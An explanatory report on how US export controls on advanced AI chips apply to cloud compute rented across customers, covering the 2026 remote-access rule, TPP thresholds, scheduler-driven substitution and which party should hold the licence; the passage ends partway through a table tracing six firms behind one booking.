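# Licensing AI compute by the firm that uses it when cloud capacity can be moved between customers

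## How computing capacity is licensed, rented and moved between customers

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient, often for a particular use. Governments have long required one for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also required one to send the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models to China and some other countries. Most of these chips are in large data centres, and many of their owners rent them out over a network. A firm can therefore use the chips' computing power, or compute, without owning them or being in the same country.

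A chip licence names an item and a recipient. After delivery, the operator, the firm that runs the data centre, decides which customer uses which chips and may change the allocation many times a day. The consumer, the firm for whose benefit a computation runs, may not be the firm that signed the rental contract. In November 2026 US officials tried to make licensing take the consumer into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the remote-access rule, requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that will provide a large volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. Remote access means using chips in another firm's data centre over a network, without taking possession of them. The rule is an interim final rule, so it is binding immediately, while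 the agency is still collecting comments.

### Export, reexport and transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues chip licences under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport is an actual shipment or transmission of the item from one foreign country to another, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile's *Reexport* page. The BIS page *Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer as a change, within a single foreign country, in who uses an item or what it is used for, so the item need not move.

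Shipping a rack of chips from California to a company's data centre in Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian company sells the rack to a buyer in Thailand and ships it there, that is a reexport. If the rack stays in place but the company hands it to another Malaysian company, or puts it to a different use, that is a transfer. Questions about rented compute mostly concern transfers, because the chips stay where they are and only the user changes.

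Whether an event needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For AI chips, the recipient test also covers the recipient's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), written when the test was new, explained that a controlled chip needs a licence anywhere in the world if it is going to or intended for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations list the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Any company that meets this headquarters test is a restricted customer, including the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, wherever it puts the chips.

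Rental fitted badly into this scheme. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that the definition of "export" dates from a time when exports were physical shipments, and describes three advisory opinions in which the Bureau tried to apply it to cloud computing. In 2009 the Bureau concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of the data its customer produces and sends abroad. In 2011 it concluded that such a company needs no special licence for foreign IT staff who can see a customer's controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that letting users run software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting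 any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

On that view, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could still rent one in Malaysia. Many appear to have done so. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened, and operators there built data centres to serve customers in China. Some of the chips were probably shipped on to China, according to the article, so the import figures are only a rough measure of rental.

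The Bureau now says that the 2023 wording, "for an entity", has always covered this rental when a restricted customer takes more than half of a data centre's compute. The National Law Review calls that reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the Bureau's earlier lobbying, noted by WilmerHale, for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it license remote access. One of the bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, said that under current law the Bureau "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on US chips. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, but it has not become law.

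The Bureau's legal authority is still strongest over physical items, and the remote-access rule relies on that authority. When an operator switches its hardware from a permitted use to serving restricted customers above a set volume, the rule treats this as a transfer (in-country) of the hardware. The National Law Review adds that the rule as written does not cover compute that a restricted customer rents in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country.

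### What TPP measures

US rules express the power of a chip as its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

where one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most of the industry used as its reference point for several years, has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing by 8 gives the speed behind the score, 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations, each of twice the length, and the score comes out the same. The National Law Review's table puts Nvidia's later B200 at about 36,000, so one B200 counts for a little more than two H100s, and AMD's MI325X at 20,919.

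Applicants calculate the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation on licence applications. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000. The remote-access rule applies above 12,000,000, which the National Law Review converts to 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100-class chips.

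TPP measures the hardware's peak performance, based on the manufacturer's figures, and does not count the work done. A chip that sits idle for a month has the same TPP as one that runs at full load. A customer who uses a thousand chips for an hour has used hardware with a hundred times the aggregate TPP of a customer who uses ten chips for a hundred hours, though both have used a thousand chip-hours. This matters a good deal for rental but hardly matters for shipments, since the recipient of a chip can run it as much as it likes.

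The Bureau has already had to change how it measures chips once because buyers could substitute one kind of hardware for another. Under its first rule, the Bureau considered both a chip's processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The 2023 revision replaced the connection speed criterion with one for performance density, which was meant to keep buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

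### The US controls by date

The rules in this list are all the Bureau's.

- 7 October 2022: first controls on advanced AI chips and supercomputers.
- 25 October 2023: publication of the revised controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 17 November 2023: the revised controls take effect, including the test of headquarters and ultimate parent.
- 4 April 2024: corrections take effect, a date that Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) gives.
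- 2 October 2024: *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), on advance approval of data centres.
- 5 December 2024: *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- 15 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, in full the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
- 16 January 2025: *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on chip foundries.
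- 13 May 2025: announcement that the Bureau will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it meanwhile, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.
- 12 January 2026: the House passes the Remote Access Security Act.
- 15 January 2026: *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on certain chips for China.
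- 31 May 2026: guidance, the subject of Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), that shipments to restricted customers need a licence wherever the customer is located.
- 16 November 2026: the Bureau files the remote-access rule for public inspection.
- 19 November 2026: publication of the rule, on the date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*; it takes effect the same day.

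### How a provider rents out chips

Different parties may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips, control the logins and use the compute. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that this was partly why the Bureau revised its approval scheme for data centres in January 2025. The operator is the party that assigns chips to customers, and it may own none of the hardware.

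Operators sell capacity on three main kinds of terms. Customers with steady needs reserve it, committing to pay for a number of chips over months or years. The contract normally fixes the type of chip, the quantity and the region, but lets the operator choose the individual machines. Customers with sudden needs buy on demand, by the hour or less, with no guarantee that chips will be free. The cheapest capacity is interruptible, meaning the operator rents out spare chips but may take them back at short notice. Spare chips can include ones that another customer has reserved but isn't using, if that customer's contract lets the operator resell them.

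Software called a scheduler assigns customers' jobs to machines. When a job arrives, the scheduler gives it free chips of the right type, taking account of the customer's priority. If the chips must exchange data quickly, it selects ones close together on the network where possible. If a machine fails, the scheduler can restart the job elsewhere from its last saved state. Large customers often run a second scheduler inside their own allocation to divide the chips among their teams or their own customers. The operator can see that these machines are busy, but it usually can't see which team or customer is using them.

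Customers can also resell the capacity they rent. A company that has reserved too much may sublet the surplus. A broker may rent from several operators and sell the combined capacity under its own name, and one cloud company may rent from another to cover a shortage. Each resale adds another contract to the chain between the operator and the final user, and resellers have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists private.

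Capacity used for smaller jobs, or for answering queries from a finished model's users, is much easier to move between customers than capacity used to train a very large model. A company training such a model may take a whole hall of a data centre for months, with thousands of chips wired together for that purpose, and both the company and the cloud provider then know quite well which machines it has.

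### An invented provider

The example used throughout is an invented provider that runs 10,000 H100-class chips at two linked data centres. Linked data centres are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule, they also balance workloads and replicate data between them, and a digital link is enough for them to count as linked.

The provider received 6,000 of its chips under an export licence and the other 4,000 outside it. In this example, the licence forbids restricted customers from using the 6,000. Permitted customers are using 6,500 chips, a restricted customer is using 3,000, and 500 are idle.

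The provider therefore has two lists that each add up to 10,000. The purchasing department lists chips by serial number and how they arrived, while the sales department lists capacity by customer. Ordinary business doesn't require anyone to match the two lists.

### Four kinds of substitution

Substitution means serving a customer with one unit of capacity in place of another that does the same work. There are four kinds, and an inspector could learn much more about some of them than others from the operator's records.

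The simplest form of substitution is movement within the pool. Suppose a restricted customer's jobs are running on chips outside the licence. If some of those machines fail, the scheduler restarts the jobs on whatever machines are free, and if those contain licensed chips, the licence is broken without anyone having decided to break it. The same thing can happen between linked sites, though less smoothly, because the link between two sites is slower than the wiring inside one. A training run whose chips exchange results many times a second can't readily be moved to another site or split between the two, while a service that answers users' queries can send the next query to the other site at once. This kind of substitution leaves a direct trace, because a scheduler's log normally records the customer's account, the machine and the time of each job. To use the log as evidence, an inspector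 must also be able to match the machine to a chip's serial number and the serial number to a licence, and the operator must have kept all three records.

Displacement is a more awkward case, in which the operator uses licensed chips for permitted customers to free other chips for a restricted one. The example provider can do this and still comply with the letter of its licence. It fills all 6,000 licensed chips with permitted customers' work. Of its other 4,000 chips, 500 run the rest of the permitted work, 3,000 run the restricted customer's work and 500 sit idle. No restricted job runs on a licensed chip. But without the licensed delivery, the provider would have had only 4,000 chips for all its customers, and might well have had far fewer than 3,000 to spare for the restricted one.

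The logs show permitted customers moving onto the new chips and the restricted customer then moving into the capacity they left. Each move is lawful on its own. Whether the sequence is a displacement depends on what the operator would have done otherwise, which no log records. An inspector could compare allocations before and after the licensed chips arrived, but a permitted customer may have had its own reasons to move. US officials have nonetheless set a similar condition for chip manufacturing. Under the January 2026 terms for licensing certain chip sales to China, printed in the Federal Register, making those chips must not use global foundry capacity (the capacity of the factories that make chips) "that would otherwise be used" to make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. This condition also depends on an alternative that cannot be observed.

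If the example provider turns the restricted customer away, the customer can rent from another operator, or from a broker who rents from several. Large buyers already use more than one provider. On *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the AI Diffusion Rule, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. The restricted customer might rent inside the United States, where the remote-access rule doesn't apply. It might also return to the same provider through a broker, and some of the 6,500 chips in "permitted" use would then serve a restricted customer.

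Each operator's records show only part of such a move. The first operator sees a contract end, and the second sees a new account open, possibly in the broker's name. Only someone with both operators' records and the broker's could trace the whole move. The remote-access rule covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, but legal coverage alone does not supply this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing capacity contracts may not give them the right to find out.

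Finally, a restricted customer can stop renting chips and buy what the chips produce. It might buy a finished model, which is a file of numbers that it can copy and run on its own hardware, often far smaller. It might send its data to a training service and get a model back. Or it might pay for answers from a model that someone else runs. In each case a permitted company does the computing, and the restricted customer never logs in to the data centre.

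When a permitted company trains or supplies a model for a restricted firm, the restricted firm usually doesn't appear in the operator's records. They show a permitted company running a large job for some weeks, and the finished model leaves as an ordinary file transfer. An operator that sells the training or the outputs directly to the restricted firm does have the buyer's account and bills. Jones Day, in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), interprets the remote-access rule as requiring a licence where remote access is used to train or supply models for restricted firms. WilmerHale interprets it similarly but emphasises that the requirement applies where there is knowledge that a permitted customer may be doing this.

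Buying a trained model or its answers is an imperfect substitute for renting the chips. The buyer gives up control over the training and has to show its data or questions to another company, which a military user in particular may refuse to do. This kind of purchase is also the hardest to convert into a number of chips, because a seller can copy one trained model for fifty customers with almost no further computing, and a chip that answers queries commonly processes several customers' questions in the same batch.

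### Which chips did the restricted customer use?

At the end of a month, the example provider's sales department can tell an inspector that the customer used 3,000 H100-class chips and what it paid. With good logs, an engineer can also list every machine that ran the customer's jobs. That list may well have far more than 3,000 entries, because the scheduler kept moving the jobs, and over a month they could have passed through most of the pool.

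The list would be accurate, and commercially it would mean nothing. The customer paid for a type and quantity of chip. Had the scheduler picked entirely different machines, the customer's work would have finished at the same time and at the same price, and the provider's revenue would not have changed. It's a little like asking a bank which banknotes it lent to a borrower. Worse, the provider can arrange the answer in advance. The restricted customer's 3,000 chips' worth of work fits entirely among the 4,000 chips outside the licence, and it fits just as well among the 6,000 inside. A change in the scheduler's settings takes the provider from full compliance to total breach, or back, while every customer gets exactly what it got before. (For a customer with a hall of its own the question does have a plain answer, but the provider can still choose which hall to offer.)

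The regulator may still need to know which chips a customer used, partly for practical reasons. If the Bureau wants to revoke a licence or order an operator to disconnect chips, it has to specify which ones. Calculating aggregate TPP also depends on which chips are counted. In a pool that mixes generations, a thousand chips could total 15.8 million if they are H100s or 36 million if they are B200s. A pool may also mix chips licensed with conditions, chips free of conditions, and chips that US law does not reach. Morrison Foerster notes that a covered US chip stays covered after someone builds it into foreign-made equipment or mixes it with foreign-made items. That stops an operator from escaping control by mixing its stock, but it does not identify which customer used the covered chip.

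The remote-access rule avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on how much compute a data centre makes available to restricted customers, whichever chips supply it. Under the Bureau's reading of the 2023 rule, the test is whether a restricted customer takes more than half. The two tests can give different results, since the example provider's restricted customer takes well under half the pool but far more than 758 chips. Neither test requires tracing a job to a serial number. But the offence behind both is still the export, reexport or transfer of an item without a licence. If the chips were already installed when the restricted customer arrived, the Bureau has to show that the end use or end user of some item changed. An operator with a well-mixed pool can reply that the new customer did not change the end use or end user of any particular chip.

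## Choosing who must hold the licence

Every licence needs a holder, a company that applies for it, accepts its conditions and answers for breaking them. When chips go into a buyer's own building, the obvious holder is whoever ships them, because shipment is the last good chance to keep them from the wrong recipient. Rental has no equivalent moment. The seller delivers the chips once, but the operator reallocates capacity every day, and a new consumer can start work without anyone moving a machine. A regulator could license the seller, the operator or the consumer, but whichever it chose, there would be some activity it couldn't see.

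### Seller, operator and consumer

The chip seller has the best information about the hardware. It knows the model, quantity and destination of each delivery, so it can calculate the aggregate TPP it has sold to an operator. It doesn't normally know whose jobs run on the chips afterwards, and although it can refuse further orders, it can't take back chips it has already delivered. Regulators like to put duties on sellers because they can enforce those duties. Nvidia and AMD are US companies, so the US government can fine them without the help of a foreign court.

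In the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, officials could learn from the seller's records what the company had bought, but they had to visit it to find out how it was using the chips. According to the government timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In 2025 officials visited the company to check how it was using its equipment and interviewed its chief executive, and a criminal investigation followed. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, which affects only future purchases. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, and the investigation is still open.

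A seller with enough market power can also police its customers by contract. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* describes the 51 percent as a share of services, and adds that partners must join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. The test is crude. The invented provider passes because its restricted customer uses only 3,000 of the 9,500 busy chips, or 32 percent, but an operator with 100,000 busy chips could give 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and also pass.

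The operator sees much more of how the compute is used. It has the accounts, the bills and the scheduler's logs, and it can suspend a customer within minutes. But it often can't see who stands behind a broker, or how a large tenant divides its own allocation. How easily a regulator can punish an operator depends on where the operator does business. A US cloud company with a site in Malaysia has most of its assets within reach of US courts. A locally owned operator may have none within their reach, and the Bureau's main leverage over it is control of its next delivery of chips. That leverage is much weaker if the operator already has all the chips it wants than if it plans to expand.

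Only the consumer knows everything it uses, including what it rents from each operator, what it gets through brokers and which models it buys ready-made. If the consumer held the licence, a single ceiling could cover its use across all providers. But most restricted customers have their headquarters in countries where US officials can't freely inspect and US courts can't collect fines, and these customers also gain the most from under-reporting. In practice, operators would have to refuse service to any restricted customer without a licence, so they would still do much of the enforcement. None of the US designs makes the restricted consumer the licence holder.

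The table shows which forms of substitution each holder could catch. The entries for the consumer assume honest reporting, which is a strong assumption.

| Substitution | Chip seller | Operator | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs move between licensed and other chips in one pool | No, because it doesn't see the jobs | Yes, from the scheduler's logs | No, because it doesn't know which chips it got |
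| Licensed chips free other chips for a restricted customer | Only if it checks the operator's customers before selling | Yes, if the licence counts all service to restricted customers | Yes, if the licence counts all its use |
| A restricted customer rents elsewhere or through a broker | Only if it supplies every operator involved and all of them disclose their customers | Rarely | Yes |
| A restricted customer buys a finished model or its answers | No | Only if the operator sells them itself | Yes |

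### US designs before the remote-access rule

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created the Data Center Validated End User programme, which put the duty on the operator. In return for accepting scrutiny, an operator that the Bureau had approved in advance could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to give the United States assurances about the technology.

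The bargain partly solves the problem of punishing foreign companies, because an operator that wants quick deliveries volunteers for review and can then lose its approval. But a review of customers goes out of date as the customers change. Operators in Malaysia and Singapore, where rental to Chinese companies was growing, also gained almost nothing by joining the programme and disclosing their customers, because most chip shipments there needed no licence in 2024.

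The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept the idea of an approved operator and added a limit on where it could place its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed a cloud company with approval across many countries, if it came from the United States or a listed group of close partners, to place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those countries. The Bureau measured this by the total TPP of the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A company with 400,000 H100-class chips could therefore have placed up to 100,000 of them outside those countries. It also had to give the Bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the approval, or before building a data centre in a country it had not already told the Bureau about.

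A percentage of the whole suits interchangeable goods in one respect, because nobody has to identify which chips are licensed. However, this percentage counted chips by owner and location, so it would have been the same whether the 100,000 chips served Malaysian banks or a laboratory in Beijing. As worded, it also seems to leave out chips that a company leases from someone else.

A separate part of the rule covered rental to Chinese companies: the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says the restrictions on models would have limited computing services to China, but the Bureau said in 2025 that it would not enforce them. The allocation conditions never took practical effect either, though they were still in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations on 26 August 2026. The remote-access rule removed those conditions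 along with the rest of the Data Center Validated End User programme. National Law Review notes that the older, general programme for validated end users remains.

In January 2026 the Bureau focused on the seller, this time for sales into China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in the *Federal Register* that it would review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that under these licences the exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and that the buyer in China must vet its own customers. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must also give the Bureau a list of intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or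 five other places, or have an ultimate parent there. PolicyRisk also mentions limits on transferring model weights, which matter when a customer buys a finished model instead of renting chips.

Under this design, the seller gives the government the names of the intended users before shipping the chips, but has little evidence of who they will be beyond what the buyer says. If a Chinese cloud company takes on a military laboratory as a customer a year later, the seller may never find out, and a US inspector would need cooperation in China to check.

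### How section 744.24 divides the duty

The remote-access rule places the duty on the seller first and passes it to the operator after delivery. Its main provision is a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a covered item needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of compute to restricted customers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and it can be presumed if a data centre refuses to answer questions.

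The covered items are advanced chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The regulations identify them by Export Control Classification Number, a code that determines which controls apply to a product. Chips come under 3A090 and computers under 4A090. Certain codes ending in ".z" cover products that belong mainly in another category, such as encryption equipment, but also meet the criteria for advanced computing. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau left out 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory.

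The section applies to foreign data centres in any country. A data centre in Germany that serves a Chinese company above the threshold needs the same permission as one in Malaysia, and WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign sites that US-headquartered companies operate. The section covers direct and indirect service, whether from one site or several linked ones. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the word "for" extends the section to permitted customers that train or supply models for restricted ones.

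This design deals with displacement better than any of the earlier ones because it tests a new shipment by what the whole data centre provides to restricted customers. The invented provider already gives its restricted customer 3,000 H100-class chips, well above the threshold. If it orders 500 more and promises them all to a hospital, the seller still needs a licence, because the data centre receiving them serves a restricted customer on that scale. The provider can't avoid this requirement by keeping restricted jobs off the new chips.

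A seller with no such knowledge may not need a licence under this section. Jones Day explains that the seller must then tell the recipient that a licence will be necessary if the chips later provide compute above the threshold to restricted customers, and that whoever uses or transfers them for that purpose must obtain it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer" must apply. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that the prohibition binds a company in possession of the chips even if it took no part in the original shipment, so an operator that bought its racks second-hand can't avoid the rule by arguing that it never dealt with Nvidia. "Other party" might also cover a broker that controls a large block of capacity, though a broker that only passes on logins could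 argue that it transferred no hardware.

Suppose the invented provider's restricted customer had started with 700 chips, which is under the threshold. A seller that had checked the provider's customers could have shipped more chips without a licence under section 744.24, as long as it gave the notice. When the customer asked to go up to 3,000 chips, the provider would have needed its own licence, even though no chips had moved. From then on, any seller that knew of the arrangement would have needed a licence for each further delivery to that data centre.

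The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so an applicant can't assume either approval or refusal. Licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for whole categories of shipment, don't apply unless the Bureau provides otherwise. The Bureau can also tell a company that particular items need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion. This lets the Bureau act against a suspicious operator without first proving what the seller knew.

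One exemption covers data centres that provide compute exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app, provided someone files a report with the Bureau. Systems that generate new text, images or code do not qualify. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is, and the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

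Section 744.24 does less about customers who rent from several unconnected companies. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, and neither sellers nor operators have to add up what a restricted customer rents across those companies.

### The separate licence for five countries

The same rule contains a second requirement, in section 742.6, based on the chips' destination. Advanced chips need a licence to go to or move within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Officials reviewing an application consider US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with the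 Bureau on enforcement. Some licence exceptions still apply, unlike under section 744.24. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain approved companies.

The five-country requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must then send the Bureau a monthly report identifying the parties, their parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, TPP and quantity of the chips. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, while a locally owned operator has to get one first. Both remain subject to section 744.24 if they serve restricted customers above the threshold.

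The exclusion makes some sense for enforcement, since US companies are easier to punish, but it gives the government much less information about use. A US company's scheduler can move a Chinese customer's jobs onto new chips as easily as anyone else's, and the monthly reports cover shipments, not how much capacity each cloud customer uses.

The country licence may also give the Bureau more control over local operators than section 744.24 does. Because it applies to every covered shipment, officials can examine an operator before delivery without showing that anyone knew about a restricted customer. They could also attach licence conditions about the operator's customers. But even buyers with no restricted customers need a licence, because of what other companies in their country might do.

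### Whether export law reaches use

The Bureau's authority over chip rental is in doubt because the operator keeps the chip. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule materially narrows the position the Bureau took in its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, but doesn't entirely overturn it.

When the use of the hardware genuinely changes, the Bureau can make a decent argument without claiming that renting out compute is an export to the customer. A change of use already counts as a transfer within a country. The advisory opinions, as the law firms describe them, were about whether the *user* receives anything controlled. The Bureau can accept that the user receives nothing and still say that the operator may not put its licensed hardware to the new use.

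WilmerHale argues that the Bureau appears to be using the rule to regulate a service that non-US companies provide outside the United States, under a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, that the Bureau itself seemed to think insufficient. The Bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of the Bureau's powers.

WilmerHale also notices a gap that seems more damaging. The rule requires data centres that already provide significant compute to restricted customers to obtain a licence to continue, but it doesn't identify the prohibition the licence would lift. If a restricted customer had 3,000 chips in 2025 and has the same 3,000 now, neither the end use nor the end user has changed, so it is hard to find a transfer. The Bureau could fall back on its reading of the 2023 rule, but that requires the customer to have more than half of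 the compute, and this one has less than a third. That leaves the Bureau with the threat of restricting future exports to the operator, which may work without settling whether the operator broke any law.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the power a firmer legal basis by letting the Bureau license access itself. Officials would then have to show that a restricted company used the chips, without having to describe that use as a movement of hardware. A law based on access could also cover data centres inside the United States, which the present rule leaves out. In mid-November, more than ten months after the House vote, Tom's Hardware reported that the bill was still stalled in the Senate, with about 31 calendar days left before the Senate adjourned. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before that Congress ends, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

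The Bureau may also be reluctant to use the powers it claims, which matters because case-by-case review leaves much to its officials' discretion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

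### The case for licensing use and the case against

Michael Lawler, the New York congressman who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that physical export controls don't apply to remote access, which lets China "access our tech through the cloud". Many lawmakers share that concern, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The controls exist to limit what certain companies can compute, and a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as capable as one trained on the same chips in Shenzhen. The dangers that the Bureau lists in the rule, among them weapons development and cyber-espionage, come from the models far more than from possession of the hardware. Tom's Hardware mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance prefer to train their models in Southeast Asia, and reports that the Chinese company Moonshot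 is apparently trying to do something similar in Europe. These reports don't establish how much compute is involved, but they suggest that the practice extends beyond one region.

Licensing use could also reduce the need to restrict chip exports, an argument chip sellers might find more appealing. A government that worries about use but can't control it has to restrict chips by destination, so a university in Thailand waits for a licence because of the risk from other firms' customers. If the government could control use reliably, it could allow the exports and restrict only the accounts that worry it. The Bureau adopted controls on both chips and use at once, so buyers in the five countries haven't seen this benefit.

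The industry's first objection is that it would lose sales. Udinmwen's article on Nvidia's 51 percent requirement includes the remark "It will definitely hurt business", and the government's rule is stricter for any large operator because it sets a fixed amount of compute, whereas Nvidia sets a share. Nvidia has warned its customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both it and them to legal risk, according to Tom's Hardware. The government has yielded to this kind of pressure before. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

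Supporters can reply that while good chips are scarce, an operator that turns away a Chinese company can often rent the same capacity to someone else. The rule also permits some Chinese business by exempting recommender systems and allowing smaller volumes without a licence under section 744.24. The reply is weaker for an operator that built a data centre in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers and signed its power contracts on that basis.

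In the longer term, customers may leave for suppliers the United States doesn't control. A Chinese company that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad may buy Chinese ones, and the United States then loses both the revenue and the ability to cut the customer off. At present the evidence favours the supporters. Tom's Hardware reports that many operators still prefer Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones for performance and reliability, and companies would hardly go to the trouble of renting abroad if they had something as good at home. But this describes the market before the rule has had time to change it. Orders that move to Chinese chipmakers will help pay for better chips, and how quickly those would match Nvidia's is guesswork.

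China's government objects to the rule on principle. Global News reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that China would take measures to protect its interests. An operator in a third country may well sympathise, because it needs US permission to serve a Chinese customer from its own building, on chips it has paid for, and may face Chinese retaliation if it turns the customer away. The US answers, correctly, that the chips were already subject to US export rules when the operator bought them and still are. But an operator that bought them relying on the 2014 advisory opinion could fairly say that the Bureau had told the industry something different about renting them out.

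## Identifying the firm that consumes the compute

An operator has to know who a booking is for before it can tell whether section 744.24 applies, and the name on the contract may not show this. The law firm Torres Trade Law distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing in *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (Legal 500, 2026). These can be different companies, with several others in between.

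### Six firms behind one booking

Suppose a single booking accounts for 1,000 of the 6,500 chips in "permitted" use at the invented provider, well over the 758 needed to pass the threshold. A reseller in Singapore signed the contract, and a finance company in Dubai pays the bills. The people who log in work for a software studio in Kuala Lumpur. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the studio, and a games publisher in Tokyo owns the holding company. The studio is using the chips to train a driver-assistance model for a carmaker in Shanghai.

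| Role | Firm in the example | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting party | Reseller, Singapore | The signed contract and the company register |
| Paying party | Finance company, Dubai | Invoices and bank transfers |
| Account user | Software studio, Kuala Lumpur | The reseller's customer records |
| Owner | Holding company, Cayman Islands | The studio's share register |
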